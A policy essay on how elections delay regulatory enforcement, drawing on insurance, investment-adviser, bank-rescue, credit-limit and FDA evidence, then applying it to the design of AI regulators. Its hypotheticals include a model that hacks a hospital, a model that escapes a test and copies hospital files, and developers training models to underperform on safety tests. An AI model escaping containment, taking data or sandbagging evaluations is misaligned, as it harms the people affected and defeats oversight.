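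There is also an argument for electing regulators. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that a governor who appoints a regulator is also responsible for many other things, and few people base their vote on regulation, so the governor can let party leaders and special interests shape it. If voters choose the regulator directly, the election is about regulation. They found that American states with elected regulators favoured consumers more and had lower energy prices.

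Voters see energy prices on their monthly bills and can reward a commissioner who keeps them down, but they have no similar way to judge whether an insurance commissioner is closing weak insurers in time.

### Insurance commissioners

Between 1989 and 2011, governors appointed the insurance commissioner in 38 states and voters elected the commissioner in ten. California and Louisiana used both methods in that period. Leverty and Grace found no difference between elected and appointed commissioners in years without an election, so the two groups seem to have been about equally strict. According to the 2013 draft, interventions fell by 84 percent under elected commissioners and 63 percent under appointed ones in the year before an election.

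Elected commissioners delayed interventions before every election, however safe the race, while appointed commissioners did so mainly when the governor's race was close. Interventions by appointed commissioners fell by 87 percent before elections decided by less than about five points. They fell by 34 percent before other elections, but that drop could be due to chance.

The decision rule for a governor weighing a costly regulation can reproduce this pattern with one extra assumption, that a failed insurer hurts an elected commissioner more than it hurts a governor. Voters also judge a governor on schools, taxes and crime, but a failed insurer may be the only thing they have heard about their insurance commissioner. In the invented numbers below, a governor loses 0.6 points of the vote by taking over an insurer, and an elected commissioner loses 3. As before, another term is worth 100, and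 the harm prevented by acting now is worth 1.

| | Close race (f = 0.04) | Safe race (f = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed commissioner | 100 × 0.04 × (−0.6) + 1 = −1.4, delay | 100 × 0.005 × (−0.6) + 1 = 0.7, act |
| Elected commissioner | 100 × 0.04 × (−3) + 1 = −11, delay | 100 × 0.005 × (−3) + 1 = −0.5, delay |

The bundling of many issues into one election, which Besley and Coate describe, thus has an advantage. When voters judge a governor on everything at once, they barely notice good regulation or the bad news it sometimes brings.

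The evidence of delay is firmer for elected commissioners than for appointed ones. Elected commissioners intervened 16 times in the year before an election and 30 times in the year after, while appointed ones intervened 41 times before and 36 times after. Each count covers a full year, so the season can't explain the difference. All of the delay in the raw counts comes from elected commissioners, and the 63 percent fall for appointed ones appears only after statistical adjustment. But the result for elected commissioners is based on only 46 interventions in about a dozen states.

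The draft's cost estimates follow the same pattern. Waiting until after the vote added 42 to 52 cents in costs per dollar of the insurer's assets where voters elected the commissioner, but added no clear cost where the governor appointed one.

### Three regulators for one industry

One drawback of comparing states is that those with elected commissioners may differ from the rest in other ways. American investment advisers offer another test, because state agencies, federal agencies (mainly the Securities and Exchange Commission) and self-regulatory organisations can all punish the same firm. Self-regulatory organisations discipline their own members under federal oversight. Governors have power only over the state agencies, most of whose heads are either appointed by the governor or elected at the same time as the governor.

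Berenberg-Gossler and Pina, in *Gubernatorial Elections Decrease State-level Regulatory Actions of Investment Advisers*, collected about 9,750 cases from 1990 to 2019. Advisers must list past penalties on a public form, but the raw data assign each case to the state where the firm has its headquarters. Berenberg-Gossler and Pina wrote a program that searched the case descriptions for place names and moved each case to the state where the misconduct happened, which left New York with almost 1,500 fewer cases.

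State agencies brought fewer cases starting about four months before an election for governor. The monthly estimates add up to a fall of about a fifth over the six months before the vote. Only the estimate for the fourth month before the election is statistically significant on its own, but the six are jointly significant once the analysis controls for factors such as state unemployment and the governor's party. In close races, the drop began a month earlier and was about the same size overall.

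Berenberg-Gossler and Pina found no clear recovery in the number of cases after the vote. State agencies brought significantly fewer cases again two months after the election, around the time new governors take office. The agencies may therefore have dropped some cases instead of delaying them.

Federal agencies and self-regulatory organisations showed no clear change before these elections, but this is weak evidence that they were unaffected. Federal agencies brought less than a tenth as many cases as the states did, so a fall of a fifth in their cases could not have been distinguished from chance. The self-regulatory organisations' cases were already following different trends in states with and without an upcoming election, and Berenberg-Gossler and Pina treat that comparison with caution.

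US Senate elections made no difference to state agencies, but federal agencies brought fewer cases in the month of a Senate election and more afterwards. Federal agencies don't answer to governors, but senators vote on their budgets and leadership, so regulators may be responding to whichever election affects the people who oversee them.

### German savings banks

Elections changed who rescued a failing bank in Germany, where towns and counties own the local savings banks. The mayor or county administrator usually chairs the bank's supervisory board. If the bank gets into trouble, the town can rescue it with taxpayers' money, and the mayor keeps control. Otherwise the state association of savings banks rescues it with money from its member banks and imposes a restructuring plan. The association may also merge the bank with another, in which case the mayor will probably lose the chair.

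*The Political Economy of Bank Bailouts* (Bian, Haselmann and colleagues, 2016) examines 148 cases of bank distress between 1994 and 2010. The frequency of distress did not vary with the electoral cycle, but local politicians were 30 percent less likely to pay for a rescue in the year before an election than in the year after. The association's decisions showed no link to politicians' party loyalties or ideology.

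Directly comparing banks rescued by towns with those rescued by the association could mislead, because politicians may have chosen to rescue the weaker ones. Bian and colleagues therefore used the timing of elections. An approaching election makes a town less likely to pay but should not otherwise affect the bank's future, so the association rescues some banks for reasons unrelated to their health. Banks that the association rescued cut back more, and were better capitalised and performed better in later years. The local economy did no better when the town paid, which is evidence against the defence that mayors were protecting jobs.

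In Bian and colleagues' own results, the link with elections had a good effect, though they describe it as a distortion of politicians' decisions. A mayor who feared the voters was more likely to leave the bank to the association, which handled rescues better. Voters may have been right to dislike paying for a failed bank.

The association's board consisted of local politicians and bank executives. The association differed in that its member banks were spending their own money on another bank, so they had a reason to insist on changes.

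### Interest rates and limits on borrowing

Central banks are the usual example of successful independence. Voters like low interest rates before an election, so many countries let a central bank set rates without instructions from the government. After the 2008 financial crisis, many governments adopted rules that limit risky lending across a whole economy. One such rule requires banks to hold more capital against mortgages, which makes home loans harder to get. Müller (2019) asked whether independence protects these rules too in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*.

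Müller studied 221 elections in 58 countries from 2000 to 2014. Governments were less likely to tighten limits on mortgages and consumer credit as an election approached, especially when the result was uncertain and credit was growing quickly, which is when such limits are most useful. They usually left the rules unchanged rather than loosening them, and Müller found no sign that they made up for it after the vote. The pattern did not depend on banks' influence, so the politicians seem to have been thinking of voters who wanted to borrow.

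Interest rates were lower before elections in countries where the central bank had little independence, but not where it was highly independent. Müller found little evidence that central bank independence weakened the electoral cycle in credit limits, even where the central bank set the limits itself. He found some evidence that the cycle was weaker where a financial stability committee set them.

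Müller suggests several reasons for the difference. People notice at once when they can't get a mortgage. A government can also undo part of a limit by subsidising home buyers. And everyone can measure inflation, while "financial stability" is a vague goal, so a central banker who does nothing is hard to blame. In Germany, Müller recounts in a summary of the research, parliament itself blocked limits based on borrowers' incomes eight weeks before the 2017 election, so politicians did not need to pressure a regulator.

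Regulating AI safety is more like setting credit limits than setting interest rates, because "safe" has no agreed measure and users would notice immediately if a regulator took a model away. If Müller is right, making an AI regulator formally independent would help less than the record of central banks suggests.

But the finding is in doubt. Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*, repeated the analysis in the version Müller published in 2023. They reproduced the original numbers, and the main results held when they measured regulation differently and changed the statistical methods. But the results disappeared when they added more recent years.

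They also found that the original results depend on relatively few changes in regulation. By Müller's own count, Brazil changed its capital rules for particular kinds of lending nine times in 15 years and India eight times, and no other country did so more than four times. When a rule rarely changes, a few decisions that happen to fall in election years can create or hide a pattern.

The electoral cycle may never have existed, or governments may have behaved differently after 2014. Either way, the conclusion about independence is also weaker, because testing whether independence prevents a cycle requires finding a cycle first. The evidence that committees do better is weaker still, because Müller had fewer cases to compare.

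### The Supreme Court and independent agencies

American law now gives regulators much less independence than it did when most of this research appeared. Congress had long protected the heads of some federal agencies from dismissal. For example, the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

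In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being dismissed at will by the president. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it on the president's behalf. It also doubted that independent agencies are really independent, because officials whom the president can't dismiss may become more obedient to Congress.

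The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections that probably no longer hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules for private companies, judges cases against them or sues them in federal court, and an AI regulator with real authority would do at least one of these.

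The justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On the same day, they voted five to four to uphold its governors' protection from removal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). They cited the Federal Reserve's distinct historical tradition. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in the FTC case with two colleagues, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. An AI regulator has no such tradition to rely on. The exception therefore protects decisions on interest rates, where the evidence that independence works is strongest.

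Congress can still make agencies harder for one person to control. It could require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. Commissions usually reserve some seats for the party that does not hold the White House, so a larger majority would need at least one vote from that party.

These devices do little to prevent electoral delay because they only make it harder to act. A president who wanted no new AI rules before an election could dismiss enough members to leave the commission unable to meet. The Congressional Research Service notes that such requirements might stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. They would be more useful against a president who wanted to rush through a popular but badly designed measure just before an election.

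### Who would regulate AI

The three major AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, so an AI regulator there would resemble an insurance commissioner appointed by a governor. Judging by the insurance evidence, the risk of delay would be greatest before a close presidential election, and recent ones have all been close.

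Before *Slaughter*, supporters of a more independent regulator could have asked for a separate commission whose members serve fixed terms. That would now gain them little, because the president could probably dismiss those members too. Opponents of the Commerce Department plan would need a different argument, for example that the department is also responsible for promoting American business.

Closeness to the president can also speed up enforcement, and may have done so when the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Whether or not it is an election year, a regulator whom the president can dismiss may be slow to act against the president's friends and quick to act against opponents. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would reduce the first danger but increase the second. Developers would need approval before releasing a model, so an official who did nothing would hold up the company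 instead of leaving the public exposed.

Congress may still be able to give lower-ranking officials some protection from dismissal, because the justices did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department. If so, Congress could protect the people who test models and leave the decision to block a model to the secretary. Insurance commissioners ordered fewer special examinations before elections, and so avoided learning things that would have obliged them to act. A secretary who received test results from protected staff would have to overrule a written finding to avoid acting.

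*Slaughter* concerns the federal president, so states remain free to design their own regulators. New York will soon have both an appointed and an elected regulator working on the RAISE Act. The governor appoints the head of the department that houses the Act's new office, and voters elect the attorney general. If they behave like insurance commissioners, the attorney general will hold back before every election and the office will do so only before close ones. They may behave differently, because suing an AI company from another state is more popular than closing a local insurer.

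Europe's AI Office is part of the Commission, so it is not an independent agency either. Commissioners do not face voters, but they need a national government to nominate them and the European Parliament to approve them. In the terms of the investment-adviser study, the elections that matter to the AI Office are those that affect its superiors. The most obvious is the next European election, in June 2029, since a commissioner hoping for another term may not want a quarrel with a large national government that spring. A national election matters mainly to that country's commissioner, who is one of 27.

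The handover after an election might cause more delay than the campaign. In 2024 Europeans voted in June, and the new Commission took office in December. Even without fear of voters, an outgoing commissioner may be unwilling to start a case that someone else will have to finish.

The national authorities that enforce the rules on high-risk systems are closer to elected politicians. The AI Act requires them to use their powers independently and impartially, but national governments set their budgets and choose where to place them. Given Müller's results, the legal requirement alone may not keep politics out of enforcement.

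### The case for letting elections count

For many AI rules, nobody knows the right answer, which makes electoral delay harder to call a fault. Blocking a model could prevent a catastrophe, or it could take a useful tool away from millions of people because of a risk that never existed. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority over how much inconvenience or lost income the public should accept to reduce it. The majority in *Slaughter* made a similar argument about government in general, that voters can hold officials responsible only if someone the voters elected can dismiss those officials.

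Elections also make some regulators work harder. *How the Unorganized Mass Public (Sometimes) Gets Represented in Regulatory Politics* found that elected insurance commissioners did more for storm victims when an election was near, and that regulators did more where the electorate favoured regulation. Investors also seem to have expected elected commissioners to be tougher on the industry. Leverty and Grace cite a study in which the market value of life insurers doing business in California fell when the state switched from an appointed to an elected commissioner.

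Elected officials do not always get consumers a better deal, though. Leverty and Grace also cite evidence that in states with strict controls on insurance prices, elected regulators chose higher prices. Low prices can also be a form of pandering. A commissioner who holds electricity prices down this year may leave a company without money to repair its lines, and voters are unlikely to connect a power cut ten years later with this year's low bills.

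Voters may also want too much enforcement. An elected official could gain from punishing an unpopular AI company whose safety record is better than its reputation. Maskin and Tirole's warning that elected officials may favor the majority at a minority's expense applies here, even though the minority consists of rich companies.

The democratic case for waiting also depends on voters knowing what they are choosing. A president could propose a licensing rule for frontier models in the spring of 2028, publish its estimated costs, and leave the final decision to the winner of November's election. The delay would give voters a say on the rule, and letting elections influence large, open choices like this one is easy to defend.

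An attorney general who receives a serious incident report in September and leaves it until December, after the election, gives voters no say in how it is handled. Such reports are not public, so people who might have voted differently never learn that there was anything to decide.

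## Deadlines, automatic triggers and outside enforcers

Appointed officials, like elected ones, can delay a decision unless the law specifies what they must do and when. State legislators imposed such requirements on insurance commissioners partway through the period that Leverty and Grace studied, so the same data show whether the requirements worked.

### The capital ratio

State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The association drafted a model law that every state adopted and that took effect in 1994. The law introduced prompt corrective action, which requires a regulator to step in once a company crosses a measured threshold.

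The threshold is a ratio between the capital an insurer holds and the capital it ought to hold given its risks, such as bad investments or larger claims than expected. The commissioner may take control of an insurer whose ratio is between 70 and 100 percent, even if it can still pay its debts, and must take control if the ratio is below 70 percent. For example, if an insurer needs $50 million under the formula, the commissioner may take control when it has $45 million (90 percent) and must do so when it has $34 million (68 percent). Before the law, commissioners and insurers often fought in court over whether a company was insolvent.

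The 2013 draft of *Do elections delay regulatory action?* reports that interventions in the year before an election fell by 93 percent under the old law and by 49 percent under the new one. Nearly all the improvement came from appointed commissioners. Their interventions had fallen by 94 percent before elections, but after 1994 the fall was no longer statistically significant. Interventions by elected commissioners had fallen by 88 percent, and the new law made no significant difference. The published study also concludes that limits on discretion reduce delays by appointed regulators but not by elected ones.

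This is weaker evidence than the main finding that elections delay interventions. Every state came under the law at about the same time, so there were no states without it to compare against. Leverty and Grace also had only five years of data from before the law, and most states held just one relevant election in that time. It is not clear that the delay by appointed commissioners disappeared, because the estimate after 1994 still points to a sizeable fall in interventions before elections, though it is too imprecise to rule out chance.

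The difference between appointed and elected commissioners is consistent with the decision rule for officials. In the invented example of a close race, taking over an insurer had a total of −1.4 for an appointed commissioner and −11 for an elected one, so both put it off. Suppose a legal duty to act adds 2 to each total, because ignoring it would bring lawsuits and embarrassment. The appointed commissioner's total rises to 0.6, so they take over the insurer. The elected commissioner's total rises only to −9, so they still wait.

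Commissioners also kept some freedom to wait, because the law leaves the decision to them when the ratio is between 70 and 100 percent. Insurers file their accounts early in the year, so a company that weakens over the summer may not report a ratio below the threshold until after a November election.

The ratio is not a very good warning sign of insolvency. Earlier researchers found that adding it to models that predict insolvency barely improved them. Its advantage is that a commissioner and an insurer can't easily argue about whether the company has fallen below 70 percent. A crude trigger for AI could be useful for the same reason.

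### Deadlines for writing rules

When Congress orders a federal agency to write a rule, it can leave the timing open, suggest a time frame or set a binding deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018), Congress sets no specific deadline for the vast majority of rules. When it does, the deadline is often 12 to 24 months away.

*Deadlines in administrative law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) used data on which agencies have deadlines and what happens to their rules, and found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. The Congressional Research Service puts the gain at a few months, compared with the one to two years an average rule takes. The comparison between rules with and without deadlines is imperfect because Congress tends to attach deadlines to more important rules, and most deadlines fall on a handful of agencies.

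Deadlines make agencies act faster, but agencies also move staff away from work that has no deadline. Agencies under a deadline are also more likely to issue an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has had a chance to comment on it.

Agencies miss these deadlines more often than they meet them, and in the extreme case they never issue the rule. Mastrodimos (2023) counts more than 1,400 missed deadlines. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty 2019) treats a deadline as one of several things that an agency's managers have to weigh, along with staff capacity and political feasibility.

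The White House has also overrun its 90-day limit for reviewing draft rules. Nearly 30 percent of the reviews completed in the first half of 2013 had taken more than six months, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars*. The center, which wants stronger regulation, considers the limit mandatory, but the order that set it includes no penalty for missing it.

A deadline could still reduce electoral delay if Congress chose the date with the election in mind. An official who wants to wait until after the vote can do so legally if the rule is due in December of an election year, but would have to break the law for seven months if it is due in April. Lawmakers also have a reason to prefer the earlier date. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath 2019) starts from the fact that one party's control of both Congress and the White House eventually ends. If the party in control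 sets no deadline, agencies under a president from the other party may end up writing the rule.

Congress can also attach a "hammer", a penalty that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. A 1984 law on hazardous waste banned certain disposal methods unless the EPA issued rules on them in time. A 1990 law on food labels made the FDA's proposed rules final if it had not finished them within 24 months. The Congressional Research Service judges hammers fairly effective, and more so than deadlines alone. But one case study found that the agency it examined neglected its other duties and had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

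Congress could include a hammer provision in an AI law, making the Commerce Department's proposed testing standards binding if it had not issued final ones by a certain date. A president who wanted no new AI rules before an election would then have to stop the department from proposing any, which outsiders would notice more easily than a slow review.

### Drug reviews that end just in time

The most detailed evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of decisions comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency had to review priority drugs within six months and standard ones within 12. Legislators cut the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997. If the agency met the deadline for fewer than nine drugs in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

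*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimates the chance that the agency would approve a drug it hadn't already approved. For priority drugs under the new law, the chance in the sixth month was about eight times as high as in the fourth and twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before there were deadlines, there was no similar jump in the sixth month.

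They then followed 337 drugs that the agency approved from 1993 onwards. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a severe new safety warning were 3.27 times as high as for the other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Both figures are very uncertain because few drugs receive such warnings or are withdrawn. Given its standard error, the odds ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from about 1.5 to about 32.

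Carpenter had published an earlier version of the finding in 2008, and the corrected figures are based on small numbers of drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others (about 11).

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm arises at the end of the review, when the agency writes the drug's label and consults outside advisers. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee.

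The FDA disputed the 2008 study. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reanalysed the 2012 study, correcting what they considered errors in the data and adding factors that Carpenter and colleagues had left out. They found no robust or significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, had a stake in the result, as Carpenter did in his own. The rush of approvals before deadlines is well established, but whether it harms patients is still disputed.

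Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern where no law sets a date. Regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and those drugs cause more hospitalisations and deaths. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers propose spreading approvals more evenly or holding back some drugs from busy periods for a second look.

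Their finding supports Carpenter's because it rests on different data and different dates. It also suggests that officials with a backlog will clear it before any natural break. An election is such a break, so an AI regulator might approve a batch of popular models in October and postpone unpopular orders until December.

### Review before release

Drug review is the closest precedent for the approval system in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. Companies waiting for approval would want a time limit, and Congress would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it.

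If a missed deadline counted as approval, an official afraid to refuse a popular product in the October before an election could let the time run out without signing anything. If it counted as refusal, the official could keep a rival's product off the market in the same way. A safer rule would require a signed decision with reasons by the deadline, and would send the file to a second official if none appeared. This would not stop a rushed approval. The drug evidence suggests that legislators should give reviewers more time than companies would like, and should pay for the review in a way that doesn't depend on quick approval.

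### Courts, victims, auditors and employees

Courts can force an agency to issue an overdue rule when people harmed by the delay sue under federal law. Some judges will order the agency to act as soon as it has missed a deadline set by Congress, while others weigh the missed deadline against the agency's other priorities. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which an environmental group sued the EPA six years after a deadline had passed. The judge called the delay "egregious" and set new dates. Any six-year period includes a presidential election, so this remedy can come too late to keep an agency from delaying a rule until after an election.

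The remedy also depends on the wording of the law. A judge can order an agency to write a rule if the law says it "shall", but usually not if the law says it "may". Even then, the judge can't dictate what the rule contains. A court dismissed environmental groups' claim that officials had failed to protect overfished herring, because the law only said that the commerce secretary "may" draw up a plan. New York's new AI office may adopt rules "as needed", so a similar lawsuit there would probably have little chance if the state's judges reasoned the same way. The office could still bind itself by setting deadlines in its own regulations, as agencies often do.

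Court orders are of little help when an official fails to act on a case against a company, so someone else would have to bring it. Judges are reluctant to overrule an agency's choice of which cases to pursue, as Gersen and O'Connell note.

An outside enforcer could be a victim, especially under the liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act. If a company's model hacked a hospital in October, the hospital would gain nothing by waiting for the election before suing. But a private suit needs someone who has suffered harm and knows about it. Many of the incidents that matter most for safety are near misses, and the states keep incident reports confidential.

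Illinois's yearly audits will partly fill that gap from 2028, because companies must publish a summary within 30 days, whether or not the attorney general wants them to. If an auditor reported serious failings in August 2030, voters could read about them in September, before the November election for attorney general. If the report arrived in mid-October, the summary might not appear until after the vote. A company that wanted to help a friendly incumbent could try to schedule its audit that way. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Legislators could prevent the scheduling problem by making every audit due on the same day, such as 30 June.

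Employees can reveal problems that auditors miss. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers who can deal with it. This protects against a company that hides an incident, but less against an attorney general who withholds one, because the attorney general is one of the people employees are supposed to tell. Federal authorities are a useful alternative because they answer to officials chosen in a different election.

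### AI has no capital ratio

AI laws already contain some automatic thresholds, such as the amounts of computing and revenue that bring a developer under SB 53. An attorney general can't waive them because an election is coming. But they are based on the size of the developer and its training run, and a smaller model can be dangerous if it was trained efficiently. The thresholds work for deciding who has to file reports, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which models to block.

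A trigger for blocking models would need a measure of danger, and experts have not agreed on one. The insurance formula works because every insurer reports its finances in the same form and "unable to pay claims" has a fairly definite meaning. AI tests measure what a model can do under certain conditions, such as whether it can find weaknesses in software. The results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, and they don't show how many people would misuse the model or whether its safeguards would hold.

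A known threshold also invites gaming. An insurer close to 70 percent has to find real money to raise its ratio, whereas a developer might get under a test limit by training its model to do badly on that test, without making the model any less dangerous. Keeping the test secret makes this harder, but then outsiders can't tell whether the regulator ignored a result.

The other difficulty is that tests make errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five out of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags four of them along with ten of the 95 safe ones. Then only four of the 14 flagged models, or 29 percent, are dangerous. If the law required the regulator to block every flagged model, the regulator would keep ten safe models off the market along with four dangerous ones, and would miss the fifth dangerous one.

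Whether that is worth it depends on the cost of each mistake. When Leverty and Grace guessed which insurers regulators were worried about, they estimated that missing a failing insurer costs about 40 times as much as examining a healthy one. If a missed danger costs r times as much as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above

1 / (1 + r).

With r at 40, that is about 2.4 percent, close to the 2.3 percent they calculated for their sample.

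The same formula shows why an AI trigger should start with an investigation. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is 40 times as bad as investigating a safe one, and that wrongly blocking a safe model is 20 times as bad as investigating it. For blocking, r falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 33 percent. A flagged model has a 29 percent chance of being dangerous, which is well above the threshold for an investigation but slightly below the one for a block. If a missed danger could kill thousands of people, r would be much higher and blocking every flagged model could be right. The people who set the trigger therefore have to judge how much risk the public should accept, and they can do so before anyone knows which company the trigger will affect or how close the next election will be.

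### An incident 20 days before an election

Suppose that on 16 October 2030 a New York developer discovers that one of its models broke out of a test and copied files from a hospital's computers. The state elects its attorney general on 5 November. The incumbent is in a close race for re-election and has spent the campaign praising the developer's investment in the state.

**Full discretion.** Without a reporting law, the company can keep the incident to itself. If it does call the attorney general's office, the attorney general can ask the staff to look into it when they have time, and they open a file in December. Nobody has broken a rule, and the hospital may not know that anyone took its files.

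Under a **72-hour reporting duty**, the company has to report by 19 October, 17 days before the vote. Under California's 15-day limit, it could wait until 31 October. The attorney general can still leave the report unread until after the election, because the limit binds only the company. But the report creates a dated record. A successor who takes office in January would find it, and a journalist might too if the state later released old reports. An attorney general who expects to lose has some reason to worry about that.

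**A duty to respond.** Suppose the law also gives the attorney general ten days to open an investigation, order precautions or sign a statement of reasons for doing neither. The response would then be due on 29 October, a week before the vote. Officials often miss deadlines that carry no penalty, so the law also needs an automatic consequence for missing this one. For example, it could require the office that receives the report to publish a short summary, with sensitive details removed, if the attorney general has not responded in time. An attorney general who wanted to keep the story quiet could then not do so by ignoring the report.

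The attorney general could still open an investigation and then do little with it. The law can require an official to open an investigation but can't make the official pursue it thoroughly, just as a court can order an agency to write a rule but can't dictate the rule's content. A rushed official might also sign a statement that there is too little evidence to act, which would be worse than waiting if the statement closed the case.

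A longer limit would reduce that risk, and legislators could still prevent most electoral delay without forcing a decision within days. With 30 days to respond, the answer in this case would be due on 18 November, after the election, so the rule would fail here. But it would fail only for incidents that companies discover in the last 33 days before a vote, which is about 2 percent of incidents if they are spread evenly over a four-year term. With a ten-day limit, it would be about 1 percent. Under full discretion, an official could delay responding to an incident from the previous spring.

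### Changing the date or the trigger

All of these designs depend on laws that legislators can amend. Colorado's legislators postponed their AI law within three days of introducing the bill to do so, and the EU moved its high-risk duties back by 16 months. Even if legislators could not stop an automatic trigger in October, they could raise its threshold in June.

Regulators can sometimes change triggers and deadlines without the legislature. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk by itself. The FDA began to relax its review deadlines in 2008, just after Carpenter's first study appeared, although the law that set them was still in force.

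Changing a law is at least harder to hide than not opening a case. It takes a majority and usually a recorded vote, which an opponent can use in the campaign. A state that weakened the insurance trigger would also stand out, because every other state has the same one. Legislators could go further and require that any postponement of an AI safety duty take effect only after the next election, so that those who vote for it face the voters first. But a later legislature could repeal that requirement with the same majority it needs for the postponement.
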